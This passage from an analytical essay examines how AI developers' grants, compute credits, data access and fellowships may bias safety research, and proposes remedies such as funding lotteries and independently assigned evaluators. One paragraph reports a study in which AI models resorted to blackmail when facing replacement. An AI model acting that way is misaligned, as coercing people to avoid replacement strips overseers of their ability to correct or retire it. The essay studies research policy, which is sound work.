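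In another version of the model, the official is 80% confident that people drink a lot of soda and 80% confident that they exercise too little. New research makes her think that inactivity causes obesity more reliably than she had supposed. Her estimate of the chance that obesity rises because of sugary drinks alone then drops from 80% to 50%. This larger drop depends on her overall expectation of rising obesity staying at 83.6%. If she let that figure rise to 88.4%, she would not have to change her estimate for sugary drinks.

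Explaining away also depends on how the causes combine. Freeborn and O'Connor give the exact condition, which for this example is:

chance with both causes ÷ chance with sugary drinks only < chance with inactivity only ÷ chance with neither

In the table, the left side is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, and the right side is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. If instead either cause alone raised the chance only to 20%, and both together raised it to 90%, learning that inactivity was a cause would increase the official's confidence that sugary drinks were also a cause, from 84% to 87%.

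Some harms from AI, such as a biological weapon built with a chatbot's help, may require both a person who intends to cause them and a capable chatbot. Research showing that many people have that intention would make the chatbot look more dangerous, so a developer that funded it would be drawing attention to its own product.

AI developers also pay for research on safeguards, which resembles another of Freeborn and O'Connor's cases, the distracting mitigation. The sugar industry promoted research into a vaccine against tooth decay, though no effective vaccine existed. In their example, someone who sees tooth decay increasing is 93% confident that sugar is responsible, but only 75% confident after coming to believe that there is an effective vaccine. Freeborn and O'Connor think this tactic usually requires false or exaggerated claims, because a company with a working remedy would not need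 propaganda. Likewise, someone who believes that an AI safeguard works will worry less, which is justified if the safeguard does work.

### When is a research agenda biased?

A research agenda is relevant to industrial selection only if it biases the answer to a disputed factual question. A critic should be able to name the disputed claim, say which answer suits the funder, and explain how the funded research leads readers towards that answer. Preferring different research questions is not enough to show bias, because every funder has to set priorities.

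Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a case from social media that would meet this test if they are right about its effects. The dispute is over whether platform design, and not just user behaviour, spreads misinformation and divides people politically. The companies would prefer to blame users. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage people from sharing bad content. Facebook also argued in its own study that users did more than its algorithm to cause polarisation. Fossil fuel companies similarly sponsored work on individuals' carbon footprints.

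Bak-Coleman and colleagues support this argument with examples. They did not count how often companies funded each kind of question or measure whether readers came to blame the platforms less. Their later study of high-profile papers found that industry ties were more common in misinformation research.

A developer can support an agenda in several ways, and each gives it something to select on.

| Channel | What the developer can observe | What the researcher gains | How newcomers take up the agenda |
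|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Proposed questions and past papers | Time, staff and equipment | Doctoral students learn the topic that pays for them |
| Computing credits | The planned experiment and the model it needs | More and larger experiments | Other researchers reuse the code and data |
| Model and data access | Past cooperation and intended use | Evidence that others cannot collect | Later studies copy the design |
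| Fellowships and hiring | Interests, motivation and skills | Pay, computing and a mentor | Fellows learn from mentors and may become mentors |

### Grants and pooled funds

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents, built by different organisations, interact. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and ARIA, a British government research agency. The full call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists "Research Agenda Fit" first among its selection criteria and scientific quality second, although the organisers say they judge each proposal as a whole. The three papers that inspired the agenda all came from the funders, including one from Google DeepMind.

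The grants also let researchers train successors. A team can receive up to $1 million over one or two years and spend it on doctoral students. Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects in yearly instalments that depend partly on progress towards the goals in the proposal. A team that became interested in a different question halfway through might therefore hesitate to pursue it.

The funders openly select projects that fit their agenda, but it is hard to say which disputed claim this would bias the evidence on. Google might like people to think that the danger lies in how different companies' agents interact, because then no single company is responsible, but evidence that agents fail badly in groups would hardly help Google sell them. The public and charitable partners also chose this agenda, and they have different reasons for wanting the research.

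Pooled funds can weaken a developer's influence because the developer no longer chooses the projects. One such fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Its funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and several philanthropies. OpenAI's share is $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. This is about a fifth of the total, enough for about a dozen projects of average size.

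OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected and only lets the fund support more of those reviewers had already approved. It also says it wants to support ideas that may not fit any one organisation's roadmap, which is the opposite of choosing projects that fit an agenda. The projects range from game theory to cryptography. A company could still favour an agenda by choosing which pooled fund to join, especially if it could see the approved projects first, but it would have to pay for the whole portfolio, including work it did not want.

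EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are committing $15 million to mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI. The two developers are therefore paying people to judge their own products' work. But a developer would gain little by choosing which mathematicians to fund, because mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. It would have more to gain if they were judging which proofs are important.

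Donors may share the developers' interests even if no company gives them money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the main donors to AI safety have much of their wealth invested in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a large increase in this funding depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. But a donor can have a financial interest without acting on it. Stan also reports that Coefficient Giving, the funder in question, supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated an incident involving OpenAI's rogue agents.

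### Computing credits

Developers can fund experiments on AI models with credits for their own services instead of cash. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for research on responsible deployment, risks and effects on society. It lists example questions but welcomes others, and is especially interested in applicants with little money. Because the credits work only on OpenAI's models, they could influence which company's models a poorly funded researcher studies, though $1,000 is unlikely to change anyone's career.

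Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released two such models, so it has an interest in people considering them safe. It suggests that researchers study how to estimate "marginal risk", the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. This is a reasonable question, but it tends to suit a company releasing a new model. If ten similar models are already available, an eleventh adds little risk, even if the eleven together are dangerous.

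The same list includes questions whose answers could be awkward for the company. It asks for research on the greatest risk a model could pose after release, and on how much time and effort an attacker would need to remove its safeguards. The company also says it would be useful to have proofs that lasting safeguards are impossible. A company that wanted only reassurance would be unlikely to ask for this work. The published list is broad enough to allow reassuring or awkward results, so anyone looking for bias would have to compare the projects the company funded with those it turned down.

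OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT access to academics is much larger and involves much less selection. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that researchers in the programme can use the company's most advanced models for free through 2027, and can each invite four colleagues. The programme is part of a $250 million initiative and will start with 10,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). If the models make everyone more productive by the same amount, Price's formula implies no change in the mix of agendas. But the models might speed up some kinds of research more than others, such as work that involves a lot of programming, which could shift a field even if OpenAI didn't choose who got access.

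### Access to models and internal data

To test whether a platform's algorithm promotes harmful posts, a researcher has to see what the algorithm does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that social media companies have given outsiders some data on what people post, but very little on what people see or how the companies' systems choose it. Researchers have therefore concentrated on users. The companies did not have to reject any critical proposals to cause this, because nobody could have carried out the research.

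Companies also decide who gets better data. Meta ran a large collaboration with academics through two lead researchers who already had ties to the company. The leads could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier data-sharing programme, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". The arrangement favoured researchers who had cooperated before, and gave them data that could get their work into a leading journal.

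Even favoured researchers may receive incomplete data. Researchers in the earlier programme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data and had already produced several papers when they learned that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had left these users out on purpose. In a newer project, four laboratories are receiving data on teenagers' use of Meta's platforms but may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. They therefore could not discover, as Meta's internal research did, that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

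Bak-Coleman and colleagues also chose these examples to support an argument. The examples do not compare researchers who got access with similar researchers who were refused it. Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict data, such as protecting users' privacy, and many tightened their rules after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data.

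AI developers control access to their models in much the same way. OpenAI's safety fellows get credits but cannot use its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mainly use public services and open-source models. OpenAI argues that developers are well placed to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theory and unusual ideas. This division of labour may be efficient, but it means that a developer's employees produce much of the evidence on how its newest models behave, apart from occasional outside reviews such as METR's. If a dangerous behaviour appeared only in internal use, outsiders could study the public version carefully for years and conclude that the model was safer than it was.

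### Fellowships and hiring

AI fellowships resemble the training in Holman and Bruner's simulation because newcomers learn from a mentor who often suggests the project. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on questions that match the company's research priorities. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and more than 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company full time.

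Anthropic offered each fellow in the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 over four months. It said good candidates would be "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI" and interested in a full-time job at Anthropic. Although any employer would want people who share its aims, this wording favours people with a particular combination of views. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are a fantasy is unlikely to apply, and so is someone who thinks they are so serious that nobody should be building advanced AI.

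People who study AI risk disagree about whether companies can make advanced AI safe while continuing to develop it. A developer benefits if researchers believe this is possible, and its fellows probably believe it more often than others who study AI risk. That does not show that their research is biased, since a fellow who expects a safeguard to work may test it as strictly as a sceptic would. But sceptics might choose other projects, such as looking for reasons why no safeguard of that kind could work.

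OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship in April, to run from September to February. Its priorities include safety evaluation, privacy, misuse and the oversight of AI agents, and OpenAI is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. That preference selects for method as well as topic. It would bias the field's beliefs about danger only if experimenters and theorists tended to reach different conclusions, which nobody seems to have measured.

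Both companies' fellows can work in the same building in Berkeley, run by Constellation, an organisation that also manages Anthropic's applications. Researchers who work in the same place may come to share an agenda even if their sponsors compete. Independent programmes could offset this with a wider choice of mentors. MATS, a non-profit, runs a ten-week fellowship with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. It pays fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing.

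Hiring takes researchers away from the independent part of the field, an effect that Holman and Bruner's model leaves out. Suppose 100 researchers finish their training, of whom 60 study safeguards and 40 study whether safeguards can fail in principle. A developer hires 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. That leaves 30 independent researchers working on safeguards and 35 working on their limits, so the independent part of the field has shifted away from the developer's agenda.

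A developer that hires people for their agenda could make its preferred questions more or less prominent in the published literature, depending on how much of their work it publishes. Safeguards account for 71% of all the papers if each person it hires publishes three times as much as an independent researcher, but only 46% if it keeps all their work secret.

### How AI differs from drugs

Unlike the makers of the heart drugs, AI developers do not all want the same conclusion, and one company may want different conclusions at different times. Evidence that a model is safe helps its developer release it. Evidence of danger can also help, if the developer wants to show how powerful its models are or argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. A company that gives away its models' weights would like people to think open models are safe, while a competitor that keeps its weights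 private might prefer people to think they are unsafe.

If companies with opposing interests fund similar amounts of research, their preferences should partly cancel out. They would not cancel out on a question where all the developers want the same answer, such as whether society can adapt to AI quickly enough without slowing it down. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes resilience as the work of a generation and announces it as the OpenAI Foundation's next major programme. Research on how to withstand AI's effects is worth doing, but optimistic findings would suit every company in the industry, so it would be a sensible place to look for bias.

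Developers fund some unflattering work. Anthropic's fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or had conflicting goals. Other fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable weaknesses in blockchain programs. A drug company doing the same would have paid Winkle to look for more deaths. These results suggest that Anthropic does not fund only reassuring work. They are weaker evidence that it has no preferred agenda, because the blackmail study did not single out Anthropic's models and a company that warns about AI's dangers can use such findings to support its case.

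Developers also do much of the research themselves. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation totalled $267 million over four years. Most of Meta's spending had nothing to do with its effects on people, but if even 1% did, that would be $438 million in one year. A company with so many researchers of its own has less need to find sympathetic outsiders, and can influence the evidence by choosing which internal studies to publish. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including by deleting evidence. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees were right, this was suppression rather than industrial selection.

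Outside researchers matter to a developer because readers trust them more than its own staff. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this is why technology companies support academics. Developers therefore have a reason to fund outsiders who already share their priorities, but also to include a few critics, since readers would be less likely to trust the research if every grant went to an ally.

Finally, researchers choose whom to work for, as some of Neal's psychologists did when they refused to work for the prosecution. Suppose 500 researchers study safeguards and 500 study how governments could halt AI development. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second apply for a developer's fellowship, the developer receives 200 applications from the first group and 50 from the second. If it accepts one applicant in ten by lottery, it will take about 20 people who study safeguards and 5 who study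 a halt, so about 80% of its fellows will work on safeguards even though it showed no preference.

If researchers' agendas affect whether they apply for a developer's support, the effect on the field is the same as if the developer had picked recipients for their agendas, because Price's formula depends on who receives the extra support and not on why. A researcher who compared accepted with rejected applicants would find no difference in their agendas. To detect the bias, the researcher would have to study the people who never applied.

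## Which funding rules and research standards counter the effect?

Holman and Bruner found that public funding can make the bias from industry money worse. They extended their simulation with a public agency that gives extra trials to any scientist who runs more than 75 per round. When the agency counted industry-paid trials toward the 75, the community became less likely to choose the better option. Excluding those trials made the community significantly more accurate.

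The difference lies in who passes the agency's threshold of 75 trials per round. Scientists without company money run between 50 and 100 trials per round, so half of them pass. If a company pays for 20 more trials, its scientists run between 70 and 120, and 90% of them pass. If the agency ignores the 20 extra trials, the share who pass falls back to 50%.

Suppose again that the company funds 5 of the 20 scientists and that each public grant pays for 100 trials per round. The next table applies the Moran approximation to the scientists' average output.

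| Public agency | Average trials, company-funded scientist | Average trials, other scientist | Five's share of new trainees | Chance that a company-funded method takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 75 | 30% | 70% |
| Counts all trials | 185 | 125 | 33% | 86% |
| Ignores industry-paid trials | 145 | 125 | 28% | 55% |

Public money increases the share of trials run by the company's five scientists if their advantage in winning grants is greater than their existing advantage in output. Here it does, because they are 1.8 times as likely as their colleagues to win a grant but run only 1.27 times as many trials. A more demanding agency would do more harm, because with a threshold of 100, 40% of the company's scientists would pass and nobody else would.

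Holman and Bruner report this comparison only for F = 20, and a larger boost can reverse the result. At F = 100, the company's scientists would all pass the threshold of 75, which would make them twice as likely as the others to win a grant. But they would already be running 2.33 times as many trials as the others. Public money would slightly reduce their share of trainees, from 44% to 42%, even if the agency counted industry-paid trials. If it ignored those trials, the share would fall further, to about 38%.

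Many industry-funded researchers in the heart-drug case also had NIH grants, although Holman and Bruner do not show that industry-funded papers helped win them. They use the simulation to question the common advice that scientists who take industry money should also seek funding elsewhere. Other funding may protect a scientist's independence while giving the company's preferred methods a second source of support.

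### Can a public agency tell who took industry money?

An agency can ignore industry-paid work only if it can identify it. In the example above, the agency would have to recognise two thirds of the company's scientists just to avoid increasing their share of trainees. If it recognised only 40%, about 74% of the company's scientists would pass the threshold, compared with 50% of everyone else.

Disclosure in technology research may fall short of that standard. In the study of high-profile social media papers, 49% had industry ties, but readers could have identified ties in only 20% of all the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. Because the first figure counts people and the second counts papers,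 the gap is only weak evidence of how much disclosure is missing. Some authors named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute these gaps mostly to lax norms rather than concealment. They suggest that journals ask authors about industry ties several times during publication, audit old papers and share a database of competing interests. The database would be especially useful to a public agency, which has to judge a scientist's whole record. But it would also have to cover access to data and computing power, since scientists can use these to produce papers without any grant to declare.

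Ignoring industry-funded work has drawbacks even when scientists fully disclose their funding. The agency would disregard good research along with the rest, and scientists would have a new reason to hide their funding. Holman and Bruner expect opposition to the idea.

### Would lotteries help?

Industrial selection can occur only if scientists use different methods, the system turns output into influence, and a funder can choose whom to support. Grant lotteries weaken the link between output and influence. If the public agency in the example gave grants to half of the 20 scientists by lottery, the company's scientists would train 28% of newcomers on average. The result would be the same if the agency ignored industry-paid trials, but with a lottery it would not need to know who had taken industry money.

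In the simulation, a lottery sacrifices nothing, because a scientist's output is unrelated to the accuracy of her method. Real funders worry about paying for bad research, so they ask reviewers to screen proposals first. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, found no funder that had run a lottery without this step. They simulated several designs with reviewers who made random errors and favoured an irrelevant attribute, such as the applicant's gender. Reviewers could favour industry-paid output in the same way.

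| Design | Some funders that have used it | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers choose, and a lottery breaks ties | Swiss National Science Foundation, Research Council of Norway | About as biased as ordinary peer review |
| Reviewers choose some winners, and a lottery chooses the rest from the other good proposals | Volkswagen Foundation, Austrian Science Fund | Depends heavily on how many winners the lottery chooses |
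| A lottery chooses among all proposals that reviewers consider good enough | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy | Much less biased, but worse at funding the proposals that reviewers would have ranked highest under ideal conditions |

Screening applicants before a lottery can bring the bias back. If reviewers admitted everyone who had run more than 75 trials, company-funded scientists would again be 1.8 times as likely to win. Feliciani and colleagues found that when money was scarce and the quality threshold was high, a lottery with screening was markedly more biased than one without. To counter industrial selection, reviewers would have to judge whether the proposed study was sound and give no credit for a long list of publications.

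The British Academy has used a lottery for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). We cannot tell from this overall rate whether the check favours some applicants over others. In the example with 20 scientists, the overall pass rate is also 60%, but it is 90% for those with company money and 50% for the rest.

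Applications to the scheme rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round. The share of awards going to independent researchers or to universities outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%. The British Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to judge the research itself, and its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026) describes the lottery as continuing. Because the published figures compare the scheme before and after the change, other causes could explain the differences. In *Research funder's handbook*, Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues urge funders to plan such trials with baselines and control groups. The Academy's announcement gives no figures on winners' industry ties or methods.

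A lottery can also test whether grants increase output, which industrial selection requires. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers who had reached the lottery stage of a New Zealand scheme. Over an average of 3.8 years, the winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39). For a scientist of average output in Holman and Bruner's simulation, F = 20 means 1.27 times as much work, which is within that interval, and F = 100 means 2.33 times as much, which is above it. Steady company support may have a larger effect than one public grant, and the losers may have found money elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every grant gives its holder a large advantage.

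Critics of funding lotteries argue that reviewers' judgments are useful. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected. Those with the best average review scores later received more citations than a random draw from the same pool would have. However, the study involved finished papers, not proposals, and the draw included papers that a funder's quality check would have removed. Citations are also an awkward measure here, since social media papers with industry ties attracted more of them.

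Reviewers' choices near the cut-off are much less reliable. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded projects would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. In *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) estimate that applicants together spend 100 to 500 working days on proposals for each project that wins funding. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) concludes from a mathematical model that a partial lottery would reduce this wasted effort, but would also lower the average scientific value of the funded projects.

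Whether a lottery harms a field in the long run depends on how well reviewers can judge unfamiliar ideas. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated scientists exploring a grid of possible projects, some more valuable than others. Reviewers picked the most valuable proposals but could recognise value only near projects that someone had already tried. Over 50 simulated years, random funding produced significantly more valuable results on large grids, because it let scientists try projects that reviewers could not assess. Its advantage shrank as reviewers became able to judge less familiar projects. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model.

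Avin's simulation does not include a company. If it did, the lottery would have a drawback, because preserving varied work would give the company more methods to choose from. Funders would have to weaken the link between output and influence enough to outweigh this.

### When shared standards help, and when they don't

When a regulator sets how drugs must be tested, companies have fewer methods to choose between. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, uses this point to defend rules that keep drugs off the market until they pass set tests. Some libertarians want to abolish such rules because the rules impose the same balance of risk and benefit on every patient. Beyermann develops the most promising alternative he can, a system he calls Certified Capitalism for Pharmaceuticals. He objects that industry might bend the science more easily under this system, but concludes that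 existing evidence cannot settle whether it would. He also sees patents as part of the problem because they can give some companies enough money to practise industrial selection.

The simulation supports the basic idea, because the company has less influence over newcomers when methods are more alike, and none when everyone uses the same method.

But everyone then shares any error in that method. The next table compares the risks at σ = 0.05, using the earlier calculations.

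| How the field reaches its answer | Chance that it wrongly favours the drug |
|---|---|
| It gives all 20 original methods equal weight | Less than 0.1% |
| It adopts one of the 20 at random as its standard | 24% |
| It has no standard, and the company funds five scientists with F = 20 until one method takes over | 43% |
| It adopts a method that the company would have funded | 57% |

In the long run, a standard chosen at random would be safer than letting the company choose which methods to fund, but much worse than keeping many methods and weighing them equally. A standard that the company helped to choose would be worst. The FDA came close to this when it accepted the suppression test after a conference that drug companies had helped to arrange. Once a surrogate endpoint becomes the standard, honest researchers have little reason to measure anything else.

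A regulator can limit this risk by accepting a surrogate temporarily while someone without a stake in the result runs a trial of the outcome that matters. CAST was such a trial for the heart drugs, but it began only after they were on the market. Waiting for such a trial before approving a drug is expensive, and if the drug works, patients go without it in the meantime.

Standards can also favour companies by requiring resources that only companies have. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this argument about open science, a movement that asks researchers to share data, use large samples and preregister their studies (publish their plans in advance). A platform can experiment on millions of users, while academics have to pay participants, and a contract may forbid them to share the platform's data. If journals treat large experiments as the only convincing evidence, they will publish more studies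 by companies and their partners.

Preregistration offers limited protection when a company controls the setting. In the 2020 election project, one preregistered study disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Researchers later learned that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. A company can also test several designs privately and preregister the one with the best result.

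### Can a pooled fund remove the company's choice?

In a pooled fund, companies pay but independent reviewers decide who gets the money. Suppose the company from the example put its money into such a fund instead of paying for 20 extra trials by each of its five scientists. If the fund divided those 100 trials equally, each of the 20 scientists would run five more, and the company's five would train 25% of newcomers, just as they would without company money.

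The company would then be spending three quarters of its money on methods it had not wanted to support, so it might stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that. The reviewers would also have to avoid rewarding past output, or they would repeat the public agency's mistake. Even then, a pooled fund would not affect grants the company still makes directly.

OpenAI says it does not influence which projects the Alignment Project funds, but outside that pooled fund it can still give more money to researchers it prefers. Those researchers could then apply to the fund with stronger records.

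### Comparing results by method

Readers can partly protect themselves even if nobody reforms research funding. In the preservative example, the company's grant raised the overall share of favourable studies, but a reader who looks at the two kinds of test separately sees a different pattern.

| Test | Favourable before the grant | Favourable after the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve weeks | 8 of 10 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
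| Two years | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All studies | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The results for each test have not changed, so the overall rise comes entirely from the change in the mix of tests. This comparison is also more reliable than giving each laboratory equal weight, because even if the first laboratory's students set up ten laboratories of their own, their work would still appear in the twelve-week row.

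A reader can't tell from the table which test to believe unless she knows that the preservative does its damage slowly. The two-year figure also rests on only ten studies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The company's funding has made the short test's result more precise, and a careless reviewer might trust it more for that reason. If the laboratory running two-year studies closed, the uncertainty in the two-year figure would never shrink.

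Someone needs to make such comparisons regularly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose an international panel on information technology, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would assess the research and disclose its members' competing interests. They do not say the panel should sort results by method, but it would be well placed to do so. Papers would need to report their methods in enough detail to be sorted, and the panel would have to choose the categories before seeing which ones changed the answer.

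### Why integrity rules miss the mechanism

Integrity training teaches scientists not to let money affect their judgement, but in industrial selection money doesn't affect their judgement. An honest scientist whose method happens to suit a company will keep using it after the training, and the company will keep funding her. Whistle-blower protection helps people who discover wrongdoing, but Holman and Bruner point out that in the heart-drug case there was no hidden wrongdoing to expose. Researchers openly disagreed about methods, critics attended the conferences, and the FDA oversaw the process.

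These rules still help against fraud and pressure, which can occur alongside selection. But they would not have replaced the contracts Winkle lost when he reported dangerous side effects. A public fund that guaranteed money to continue such work would have helped him more than protection from retaliation, because the companies did not need to retaliate when they could hire someone else.

### Applying the remedies to AI

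AI developers currently choose many of the people who check their work. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified groups and assign one to each new model, with the money coming from a pooled fund. The developer would have no say in the assignment and could not end it after an unfavourable report.

In the earlier example, developers gave all 20 additional models to the university group, whose one-hour test found a 5% success rate, rather than to the security firm, whose ten-hour test found 40%. That lowered the average from 22.5% to 14%. If a regulator had divided those 20 models equally, the average would have stayed at 22.5%. Tossing a coin for each model would be less reliable, because about 13% of the time the university group would get enough models to bring the average below the 20% limit that triggers extra safeguards.

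Random assignment only preserves the existing mix of methods. If nine of ten groups on the list used the one-hour test, a lottery among groups would produce an average of about 8.5%. The regulator would do better to assign models by method, so that each kind of test got a fixed share. It would also need to control who joined the list, because a developer that helped set the entry requirements could use them to exclude strict evaluators. If few groups qualified, the regulator might have to pay to start new ones.

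Developers also decide who may study their systems closely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want independent boards, free of competing interests, to decide who can see sensitive platform data. To protect privacy, they suggest "clean rooms" like those the US government uses for census data, where researchers can analyse data but not take copies away. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for compulsory access to platform data, though they consider its effectiveness unproven.

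A similar board could give researchers access to an AI developer's unreleased models or internal records under published rules. The rules could require competence and good security, but not that the project suit the developer's agenda. Security is a stronger objection here than with most social media data, because a leak could expose a model's weights or help someone misuse it. Clean rooms would reduce that risk, but the developer would probably have to run them, so the board would need to hear appeals when the developer restricted an experiment. Researchers who distrust the developer might still not apply.

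Someone other than the developer should also choose the test. A regulator or independent body could set the time limit, tools and scoring before the developer knew its model's results, and keep the tasks secret so that nobody could train a model on them. It should test the version the developer plans to release. Otherwise the developer could submit a specially prepared one, much as Meta's temporary measures changed the platform researchers were studying.

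Fixing the test in advance brings back the risk of a bad standard. If real attackers would let the model run for 20 hours, a 20-hour test would lead both groups to report 64%, but a compulsory one-hour test would lead both to report 5%, and their agreement would look reassuring. The regulator could guard against this by paying for a few much longer tests each year and checking whether the standard test predicted their results.
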